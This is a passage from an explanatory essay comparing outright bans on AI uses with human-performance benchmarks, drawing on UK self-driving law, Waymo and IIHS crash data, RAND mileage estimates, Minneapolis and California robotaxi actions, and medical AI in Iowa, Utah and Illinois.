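# When AI Should Be Banned Outright and When It Should Be Judged Against Human Performance

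## The two kinds of rule and how they work

Governments mostly use two kinds of rule to decide which jobs machines may take over from people. One kind judges the machine against human performance. Under section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The other kind bans the machine outright. In August 2025, Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* reserved therapy for licensed professionals, so an AI therapist breaks the law even if its patients recover faster than those of human therapists. Lawmakers face the same choice with AI that prescribes medicine, software that reads faces and emotions, machine judges, weapons that find and attack their own targets, and the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they have chosen differently from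 one field to the next.

A categorical prohibition, or ban, forbids a use of AI however well the system performs. A human-performance benchmark permits a use if the system's measured results are at least as good as those of a stated human comparator, such as the average driver, a careful and competent driver, or a medical specialist. A developer who wants to sell a product under a benchmark can present evidence of how well it performs, but under a ban can argue only that the product falls outside the forbidden class.

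### What each rule must specify

A ban needs a definition of what it forbids and a way to detect it, but lawmakers often supply only the definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in the statutes, guidance, strategies and draft bills of these jurisdictions, which include the European Union. Of the prohibitions, 90 forbid a use regardless of the system's capabilities, 24 forbid a capability regardless of how it is used, and 13 forbid a harmful result regardless of intent. The target of a ban determines when an inspector can act, because a laboratory can test for a capability before release, but a forbidden use or result can be detected only after it happens.

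How a rule is worded matters as much as what it targets. Schwab and colleagues found four formulations for loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer correct or shut down. The four have no threshold or trigger in common, so a company could comply with one and breach another. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates bars machines from autonomously hurting or deceiving humans, an assessment framework in New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for real-time kill switches, and India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.

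Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent don't specify who would detect a breach. Among those that do, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent name an outside monitor. Absolute bans have the largest gap, with 27 of 39 naming no detection mechanism. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the fact that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to administrative regimes that already have supervisors. These figures count only what legal texts contain and exclude military and national security law, so they can't show how well the bans are enforced in practice.

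A benchmark needs more parts than a ban: a comparator, a measure of harm, a sample and a body to judge the result. The choice of comparator alone can decide the outcome. The average driver's record includes the crashes of drunk and exhausted drivers, so a machine can beat that record and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The measure matters too, since a system may cause fewer deaths but more minor injuries, or catch more tumours but send more healthy people for biopsies. Somebody has to choose which of these results count, or how to weigh them against each other.

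Testing for rare harms takes a very large sample. Suppose people cause a certain serious harm once in a million uses. If a machine had the same rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* uses without causing the harm would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. So the machine needs roughly three million uses without the harm before a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than people. A machine that causes the harm a fifth less often than people would need about 140 million uses to have a four-in-five chance of meeting the same 95 percent standard.

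Most of the testing provisions in the twenty jurisdictions name a type of test but not a passing score, so they fall short of being benchmarks. A benchmark also needs a judge. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body of some kind, but according to Schwab and colleagues only the European Union's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers argued about how much a law should settle in advance long before anyone had to regulate AI. The economic version of the argument comes from Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School, whose *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, from whoever judges the conduct. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of water pollution. A list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply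 is a rule. A law against releasing "hazardous" substances is a standard, because a court decides later which substances are hazardous.

A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. The government must pay to study the chemicals before it can list them, but it can write the standard with only the word "hazardous". Once the list exists, factory owners and courts can look it up. Under the standard, an owner has to commission studies and guess what a judge will think, and the judge then has to examine the same questions. Since the government pays for a rule once and everybody pays for a standard each time it applies, Kaplow concludes that rules suit frequent conduct and standards suit conduct so varied that any one situation seldom recurs. Thousands of small dry cleaners should get a list of permitted disposal methods, but a substance that hardly anyone handles may not be worth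 the cost of a study.

Rules also tend to produce better behaviour, because people can easily find out what the law allows. Fewer of them give up harmless activities out of caution, and fewer do harmful things by mistake. Kaplow allows for an exception where the main concern is fraud, as with tax evasion, since evaders can also use a precise rule to learn exactly what to avoid.

Both bans and benchmarks can be either rules or standards in Kaplow's sense. A ban on AI that launches nuclear weapons is close to a pure rule, while a ban on "manipulative" AI is a standard, because nobody knows quite what it covers until a regulator or a court decides. Likewise, "careful and competent" is a standard until an official turns it into a rule, such as a maximum number of injuries per million miles. Britain has begun that conversion. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation records that,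 before drafting its safety principles, the government ran a call for evidence in the summer of 2025 on how to describe the safety standard and how to measure performance. Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree, since a vague law already works much like a precise one if everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular official study. The chapter *From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies the debate to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and discusses how specific the requirements should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards.

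### Regulating by performance

Rules can also be divided into design standards, which tell a firm what to build or do, and performance standards, which set the result and leave the method to the firm. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), a summary of a workshop of American regulators and researchers, gives a railway example. An order to keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view is a loose performance standard, while an order to keep them at least three feet away is a tight one. The human-performance benchmark is a performance standard, with the required level taken from what people achieve.

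American presidents of both parties have favoured performance standards. In his 1993 order on regulation, Clinton told agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible. Bush kept the order, and Obama repeated the preference in 2011, as The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* recounts. Performance standards are attractive because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply and can adopt new technology without waiting for the government to rewrite the law. This is a large advantage for AI, because a rule that prescribed a model's architecture would go out of date within months.

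Performance standards can be hard to write, follow and enforce. A regulator writing a good one has to know how the measured quantity relates to the harm, such as how much illness follows from a given amount of smoke. Firms have to find their own way to the target, and some small firms would rather be told what to do. Enforcement is the hardest part, because inspectors used to checklists must learn to judge results and need reliable data. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report broad agreement at the workshop that performance standards work well where officials can measure performance directly, as with a monitor on a smokestack. For a nuclear accident or a big fire, officials have to predict performance from simulations, and a firm may, without lying outright, build its model so that its plan comes out safe. One participant called this "legitimate self-delusion". The workshop's summary suggests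 that a design standard may be the better choice where the stakes are high and a known technology works.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, later collected failures of this kind in an essay for The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. American regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open, but adults found the bottles hard to open too, and some left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. Air bags had to pass a crash test with a dummy the size of an average man, and those that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. Similarly, an AI diagnostic system that beats doctors on average can still do worse than they do for a group that the test sample barely included, and a benchmark stated as a single average will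 not reveal it.

Coglianese argues that enthusiasm for performance standards has run ahead of the evidence, though he does not conclude that regulators should give up on them, and he grants that firms can game any kind of regulation. In 2003 he and his co-authors searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with the alternatives and found none. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) still described the case for performance standards as largely theoretical. Anyone who proposes a human-performance benchmark for AI is therefore relying on an approach that seems sensible but that researchers have hardly tested.

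### Bans of principle and provisional bans

People can support the same ban provisionally or on principle. A provisional ban rests on missing or poor evidence and should end if the evidence changes. Supporters of a ban of principle would keep it even if the machine did better than people on every measured outcome. For example, someone who opposes AI therapists because chatbots have given dangerous advice ought to change their mind when the advice becomes safer than a human therapist's. Someone who thinks a suffering person is owed another person's attention has no reason to drop their opposition because the advice has improved.

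*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) explains how to combine a ban on principle with performance testing. Regulators would first exclude every use that fails certain minimum rights, then compare the remaining options on performance. Ahn calls the rights conditions non-compensatory, meaning that no gain in accuracy can make up for a breach, although one kind of performance may be traded off against another. For example, a hiring system that recommends applicants from each group at matching rates is still defective, in Ahn's view, if applicants have no way to correct its results. The proposal is conceptual and includes no trial, and it leaves open the main point of dispute, which is which rights belong on the list. If the machine really is better, a ban also means that some people will suffer human mistakes it would have prevented, and supporters of the ban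 have to be willing to tell them so.

The test relies on measured outcomes, so a supporter of a ban can always answer that what matters is something nobody has measured. Sometimes this is a fair point about a bad metric, and sometimes it is a way of never losing the argument. One way to tell the difference is to ask the supporter to name in advance a measurement that would count. A provisional ban can also block the evidence that would end it, because nobody collects results from an illegal use unless the law allows supervised trials. Where the feared harm is a rare catastrophe, the evidence needed to lift the ban may be unobtainable, so a ban that its supporters sincerely call provisional could last as long as one based on principle.

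A legislature can revise a ban however firmly it words it. Kaplow points out that the government can change a precise rule when new information arrives, and that agencies and tax authorities do so regularly. A rule that might change is somewhat less useful as guidance, but people still benefit from knowing what it requires until then.

### Rules in between

Many laws and proposals combine the two approaches or fall between them. A human-oversight requirement lets AI assist but requires a person to make or approve the decision. A two-tier rule bans some systems in a class and regulates the rest. For example, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) would forbid AI to make nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and would set performance thresholds for other autonomous weapons, meaning those that identify, select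 and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A limit on place or task confines AI to certain roads, for example, or to certain parts of a job. Illinois therapists may still use AI for scheduling and billing, according to Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*, a law firm's summary. A ban can also state in advance the date or evidence that would end it.

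Exit terms resemble the equivalency clauses in some ordinary safety regulations. These regulations prescribe a particular design but let a firm use another method if it can show that the method performs comparably well. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead present such clauses as a way to reduce the weaknesses of both design and performance standards. A ban with exit terms applies the same idea to a whole use of AI, and in both cases the firm that wants the exception bears the burden of proof.

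## Self-driving cars: the careful and competent driver

Driving is better suited to a human-performance benchmark than most jobs. People crash often enough to leave a large record, and hardly anyone disputes that fewer deaths and injuries would be better. Britain has written its human benchmark into law, and one American company's driverless cars have now covered enough miles to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Even so, in autumn 2026 a city council and a state regulator in the United States both moved to keep some driverless cars off the road without showing that the cars crash more often than people.

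### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle for driverless use if it passes a "self-driving test". The maker must have designed the vehicle to travel autonomously, with equipment controlling it and nobody watching the road ready to step in, and the vehicle must be able to do this safely and legally. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister judges each vehicle for particular places and conditions, so a car could pass for city streets in daylight and fail for motorways at night.

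"Acceptably safe" is vague on its own, so section 2 of the Act requires a statement of safety principles with two aims: the vehicles should meet the careful and competent standard, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than they would otherwise be. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second. For example, if robotaxis became cheap enough to draw passengers off trains and buses, they could increase traffic and therefore injuries, even if they drove as well as a careful person.

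In June 2026 the benchmark did not yet apply to any car on the road. Ministers had not brought the authorisation scheme into force, and under the Act they cannot authorise a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. The government published a draft on 17 June, and the consultation on it closed in September.

### Choosing the comparator

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three standards during a four-year review. A self-driving car could have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. These standards differ in what they measure as well as in strictness. The average-driver standard is statistical and applies to a whole fleet, which could meet it while causing new kinds of crash, as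 long as it prevented more of the old ones. The no-fault standard depends on blame, so a car that braked oddly and kept getting hit from behind might pass. The competent and careful standard compares the car's driving with how a good driver would handle the same situation.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinion was divided beyond that. In their January 2022 report, the Commissions recommended that the law require the minister to publish a standard. The previous government proposed "competent and careful" as the standard, which 56 percent of respondents supported and 39 percent opposed.

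The Act allows a standard equivalent to careful and competent drivers or a higher one, and in the 2026 draft the UK government chose equivalence. It argues that this standard is already higher than the average driver's, since the average includes drunk and careless drivers. Nobody who wanted a higher standard could say how to measure it, and respondents listed many of the same behaviours for a better-than-careful driver as for a careful one. The government also wants to match a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". In June 2026 countries had not yet adopted the regulation, but the government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if they did. Extra British requirements would slow authorisation and delay the safety gains.

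Some respondents called the careful and competent standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. DG Cities, an urban research company, found that setting a higher bar could raise public support significantly. But one respondent warned that an overcautious car might provoke nearby drivers into driving more aggressively. The government's point about measurement also applies to the standard it chose, because no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the call for evidence, and people at the government's six public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. Without a clear definition, it is hard to know how much stricter a higher standard would be.

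### Behaviours in place of a number

Two people, one in the call for evidence and one in a workshop, suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or a record as good as that of the safest few drivers. The government declined, mainly because it lacked data. No company runs driverless cars at scale in Britain, and the trials are too small and too local to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. The human figures are also hard to use as a benchmark, because crash rates vary between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Above all, collision data comes only after the cars are on the road, and the minister has to decide before then.

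The draft therefore describes how a careful and competent person drives. Its ten principles cover control of the vehicle, anticipation of hazards, traffic rules, dealings with other road users and adaptation to road and weather. A few apply only to machines, such as the requirement to stay within the limits of the car's design. One principle rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a car that protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists should fail even if its average safety looked good. Another requires anyone who compares a car with human drivers to use data from similar places, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules.

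An examiner can check a car's behaviour before it carries passengers. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification authority to adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems and defines a careful and competent driver as somebody skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

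The approach is weakest in assuming that good driving behaviour will produce a good safety record. The government believes that if each vehicle drives like a careful and competent person, the whole fleet will be as safe as such people. This inference works fairly well for human learners, because someone who handles a roundabout and a school crossing in front of an examiner can almost certainly recognise a row of cones too. A machine may have some of these skills without the others. The government expects automated vehicles to drive differently from people in some respects and to bring different risks, so the Act also requires the minister to monitor the fleet and report every year on whether it is meeting both aims. Britain therefore plans to start with a driving test and only later compare the vehicles' measured results with human performance.

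### Who answers for a crash

A driverless car has no driver to hold responsible, so the Act makes companies responsible instead. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test and must be of good repute and good financial standing. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, as in a robotaxi, ministers can also require a licensed operator, who must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

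Some cars will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over when the car signals. The car must give that person enough time to respond, and must cope safely if they don't. While the car is driving itself, the Act protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way it drives. An injured person claims from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act adapts to the new scheme. The insurer pays if the car caused the crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim has to show that the car caused the crash, but doesn't have to find the defect in its software.

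Under UK law, the minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation over a single traffic infraction, without waiting for a crash or for statistics. The minister can also suspend it on suspicion while investigating. A car that did better than people on every measured outcome could therefore still lose its authorisation for breaking traffic law.

### Waymo's record

The UK government had to look abroad for evidence of how such cars perform, and turned to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of the 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 percent fewer involving cyclists. Separate research on insurance claims, also using data from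 Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general.

By June 2026 Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data site, the company reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury. That is about three serious or fatal crashes where it would expect 58 from human drivers, and about 180 injury crashes where it would expect just over 1,000.

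Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, using police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles. It leaves out freeways and weights the data towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so the company raises its human injury rate to match. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, and if people underreport those as well, the true gap in serious injury rates is wider than the published one. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

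Waymo's measured improvement over local drivers depends partly on how often those drivers crash. Its injury crash rate is fairly steady across the five areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 percent below the human rate in San Francisco but only 71 percent below it in Phoenix, although its cars had slightly fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix. A law that required a fixed percentage improvement over local drivers would hold the same car to a lower crash rate in a city where people already drive well.

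Waymo's study of its own cars needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provided one. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars were involved in 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report scrapes that a private motorist would ignore, so the researchers first had to make the two records comparable. They reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

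The result varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than in Waymo's own figures, but the institute counted all reportable crashes and used regional mileage, while Waymo counted injuries and adjusted for the streets its cars use. On injuries the two roughly agree, with 81 percent fewer in the institute's study. According to the abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, automated vehicles were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to the crash. This fits Waymo's breakdown by type of crash. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which the car in front can do little to prevent.

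None of these studies compares Waymo's cars with Britain's standard, the careful and competent driver. A sober, attentive driver crashes less than the average one, so Waymo's advantage over that driver would be smaller. By Waymo's figures, a careful and competent person would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to match its injury rate, and about nineteen times as safe to match its rate of serious crashes. The injury figure is much more reliable because it is based on about 180 crashes, while the serious-crash figure is based on only three and would change a lot with a few more. It seems likely that Waymo's cars already meet the careful and competent standard on the streets where they operate, though nobody has measured this directly.

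### How many miles it takes to prove a death rate

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are the hardest to measure, because they are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out the distance required in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. The rule for rare harms, 3 divided by the human rate, then gives the number of miles *n* that a fleet must cover without a death:

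*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

If a fleet drives about 275 million miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, so Kalra and Paddock doubted that test driving alone could prove such cars safe.

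Each death increases the distance the fleet must drive to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. After one death, it must drive far enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. The same rule gives the distances for two or three deaths.

| Deaths recorded | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
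| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Waymo's cars drove more than 200 million miles between January 2025 and June 2026, so at that pace they passed 275 million within weeks. That distance is enough only if the fleet has had no deaths. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show which row of the table applies.

The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted. If a speeding driver hits a line of stopped cars and kills someone, and one of the cars is an empty robotaxi, the robotaxi was in a fatal crash it did nothing to cause. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. A company that counted every fatal crash its cars were in would be using a stricter measure than the one behind the 1.09 figure for human drivers.

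The distances in the table also depend on which drivers and roads the cars are compared with. The 1.09 figure covers all drivers on all American roads, including freeways and country roads where robotaxis may never drive. If careful and competent drivers cause deaths at half that rate, every distance in the table doubles. The distances would also be longer in Britain, where fewer people die per mile than in America. This supports the UK government's doubts about a numerical target.

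Large safety improvements are much easier to prove than small ones. A fleet that is 20 percent safer than human drivers would need to drive more than ten billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving it. A fleet that truly caused 80 percent fewer deaths would have about an 87 percent chance of passing the test at 578 million miles, because it would still pass with two deaths.

Regulators can save time by measuring serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. They then have to assume that injuries and deaths fall together, which would be false for a car with a rare but lethal fault. They also have to treat the fleet as one driver, although its miles come from successive versions of the software and the company may have replaced the version that drove most of those miles.

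### The cost of waiting

People keep crashing while regulators collect evidence. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves compared allowing automated cars on American roads once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They modeled both policies under hundreds of scenarios for how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Over the long run, waiting never clearly saved more lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

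This was a forecast, made three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. It favours early release partly because the cars keep improving once they are in use. The case is weaker if companies can make the same progress in simulation, or if a few early deaths would turn voters against the technology and set it back by years. The second possibility is serious. A Pew Research Center poll found in February 2026 that 71 percent of Americans would feel at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

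For Waymo, the choice that RAND described has largely passed. If injuries are a fair guide to deaths, its cars have already beaten the 75 percent level on city streets. IIHS points out that American rules make companies report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates per mile, or use a benchmark to tell their good cars from their bad ones. Britain's Act could avoid this problem, since it lets ministers make companies collect and share information as a condition of authorisation.

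Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices (GHSA), complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't answer people whose objection has little to do with crashes.

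### Minneapolis: a person in every driverless taxi

In September 2026 four Minneapolis council members proposed that every driverless taxi in the city carry a human "safety monitor". The monitor would hold a driver's licence, earn at least the minimum wage, and have "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). No other American city had proposed or passed anything similar. The rule would have started in October 2027, and supporters told MPR News that the delay would give the city time to study the cars (*Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote*, 2026).

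The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and the next day Mayor Jacob Frey explained on television why he was vetoing it, as Longworth reported in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). An override needed nine votes, but on 15 October it got seven, with five against, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. The supporters promised to try again. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that neighbouring St. Paul has asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections.

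On paper, the ordinance was a human-oversight requirement. Frey's office called it "a back door ban", and Waymo called it a "de facto ban". They have a point, because a company has little reason to run a driverless taxi if it must still pay a driver. None of the terms that Rogelberg and MPR News describe would have exempted a company whose cars proved safer than human drivers. Frey also thought the ordinance would tempt the state to overrule the city, and he wants Minnesota to regulate instead. The state legislature tried to do so in the spring and failed, and it is unclear whether cities have the legal power to act.

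The ordinance's supporters argued from both safety and jobs, and a better crash record would affect the two arguments differently. On safety, council members worried about disruption to traffic and public transport. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had gone dark. Rideshare drivers' unions say the cars cannot handle severe weather and road hazards. Waymo's published record comes from five areas with mild winters, so it is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a city that spends months under snow. Results from Minnesota's own roads could settle that question, and Waymo has been testing there since November 2025 with people behind the wheel. A city could also measure how often stalled cars hold up ambulances, which crash statistics would not show.

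A monitor would help with a stalled car, since they could drive it away. Whether a monitor would prevent many crashes is less clear. IIHS warns that in the partly automated cars already on sale, the monotony of supervising the system wears down drivers' attention, and many drivers trust it too much. Both problems would be worse for someone paid to sit in a car that almost never makes a mistake.

A better crash record would strengthen the argument about jobs, because it would make the cars more attractive and put more drivers out of work. Council member Robin Wonsley argued that automation tends to push people out of their jobs, MPR News reported, and supporters fear that thousands of rideshare drivers could lose their work. Anyone who backs the ordinance for this reason would keep it even if the cars did better than people on every safety measure, so with respect to driving performance it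 is a ban on principle. They might still change their minds on other evidence, for instance if displaced drivers soon found work that paid as well.

If Waymo's figures held up in Minneapolis, supporters of the ban would have to accept more injuries to passengers, pedestrians and the drivers themselves in order to protect drivers' jobs. Riders with disabilities would also lose an alternative to human drivers, some of whom turn them away. A city could protect workers with less harm to safety by charging a levy on driverless trips and paying the money to displaced drivers. The case for the ordinance would then have to rest on something that money can't replace, such as the value of the work itself or a wish to keep large technology companies from controlling local transport. Wonsley made the second kind of argument when she said she wanted rules to put workers and local government "in the driver's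 seat".

### California: off the freeways

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for driverless cars if they do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death, according to a letter about Waymo's service from the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026). This test does not compare the cars with human drivers, so the DMV can act on a hazard without asking whether human drivers create the same one.

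The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a DMV spokesman called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

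Waymo had already tried to fix the problem once. It stopped freeway rides in May and recalled its software after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Freeway rides resumed that summer, beginning in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The DMV saw from the November incidents that the fix had not worked.

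Waymo's crash record is little help here. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 95 percent figure doesn't apply to freeway driving. Nobody had been hurt in the incidents, so they would barely affect an injury count. The relevant measure would be how often a car enters a closed work zone per million freeway miles, compared with the rate for human drivers, who sometimes do it too. The DMV's statement to the Associated Press did not include this comparison.

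A critic could fairly object that the DMV should have compared Waymo with human drivers. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will mostly go with a human driver, and if that driver is more dangerous, the ban leads to more deaths. But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, and three cars drove into one closure on the same day. The fleet's excellent average on city streets doesn't protect a road worker behind the cones. A person who drives through a closed work zone can't use a clean record elsewhere as a defence, and the DMV treated Waymo in much the same way.

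The freeway ban is a clear example of a provisional ban because it lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather evidence that could end the ban. The DMV has given no timetable and has not said how reliable the system must be, so it has a good deal of discretion over when to end the ban.

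Britain's draft principles would require self-driving vehicles to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and to respond safely to the emergency services. A car that drove as Waymo's did on those two days in November would breach both principles, even if it had never injured anyone.

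## Medical AI: prescribing in Utah, therapy in Illinois

American regulators have banned some medical uses of AI and judged others by their performance. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let a machine diagnose an eye disease with no doctor reading the images, because it had beaten accuracy targets set before its trial began. Since January 2026 Utah has been testing whether a chatbot can renew prescriptions as safely as physicians do. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 without specifying any result that would change the rule.

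### The eye test of 2018

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything. Early treatment saves sight, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, built a system called IDx-DR to check for this damage in an ordinary clinic. A staff member photographs the retina, and the software tells the clinic either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year.

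*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Its two main targets were sensitivity above 85 percent (the share of people with the disease whom the test catches) and specificity above 82.5 percent (the share of people without the disease whom the test clears). The researchers checked the machine's results against those of a reading centre in Wisconsin, where trained graders worked from wider photographs and from retinal scans that the machine did not receive. The machine reached 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018.

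The trial needed both targets because a test can always catch more disease by raising more false alarms. About 24 percent of the participants had the disease. Out of 100 participants, the machine would correctly refer about 21 and wrongly refer about 7, so a quarter of its referrals would be unnecessary. In a clinic where only 10 percent of patients had the disease, about half of the referrals would be unnecessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a wasted appointment is compared with a missed case, and the FDA in effect settled that question when it accepted the two targets.

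The targets were fixed numbers, whereas a strict human-performance benchmark would have been based on doctors' results. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which eye doctors who examined the retina directly caught 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases, judged by the same kind of standard. If the FDA had only required the machine to match those doctors, a much worse one could have passed. The machine's true sensitivity could still be below the target, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent.

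The researchers measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see who went blind, which was reasonable because ophthalmologists already knew that early treatment prevents blindness. Few other uses of medical AI have such a well-established link between a correct answer and a better outcome.

### How Utah's pilot works

Utah law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive state rules for a company for a limited time in exchange for data. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives Doctronic, a health technology company, twelve months in which the state will not enforce certain licensing rules against its AI. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

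A patient first proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks this against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a physician. It must also do this whenever a patient or pharmacist asks. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

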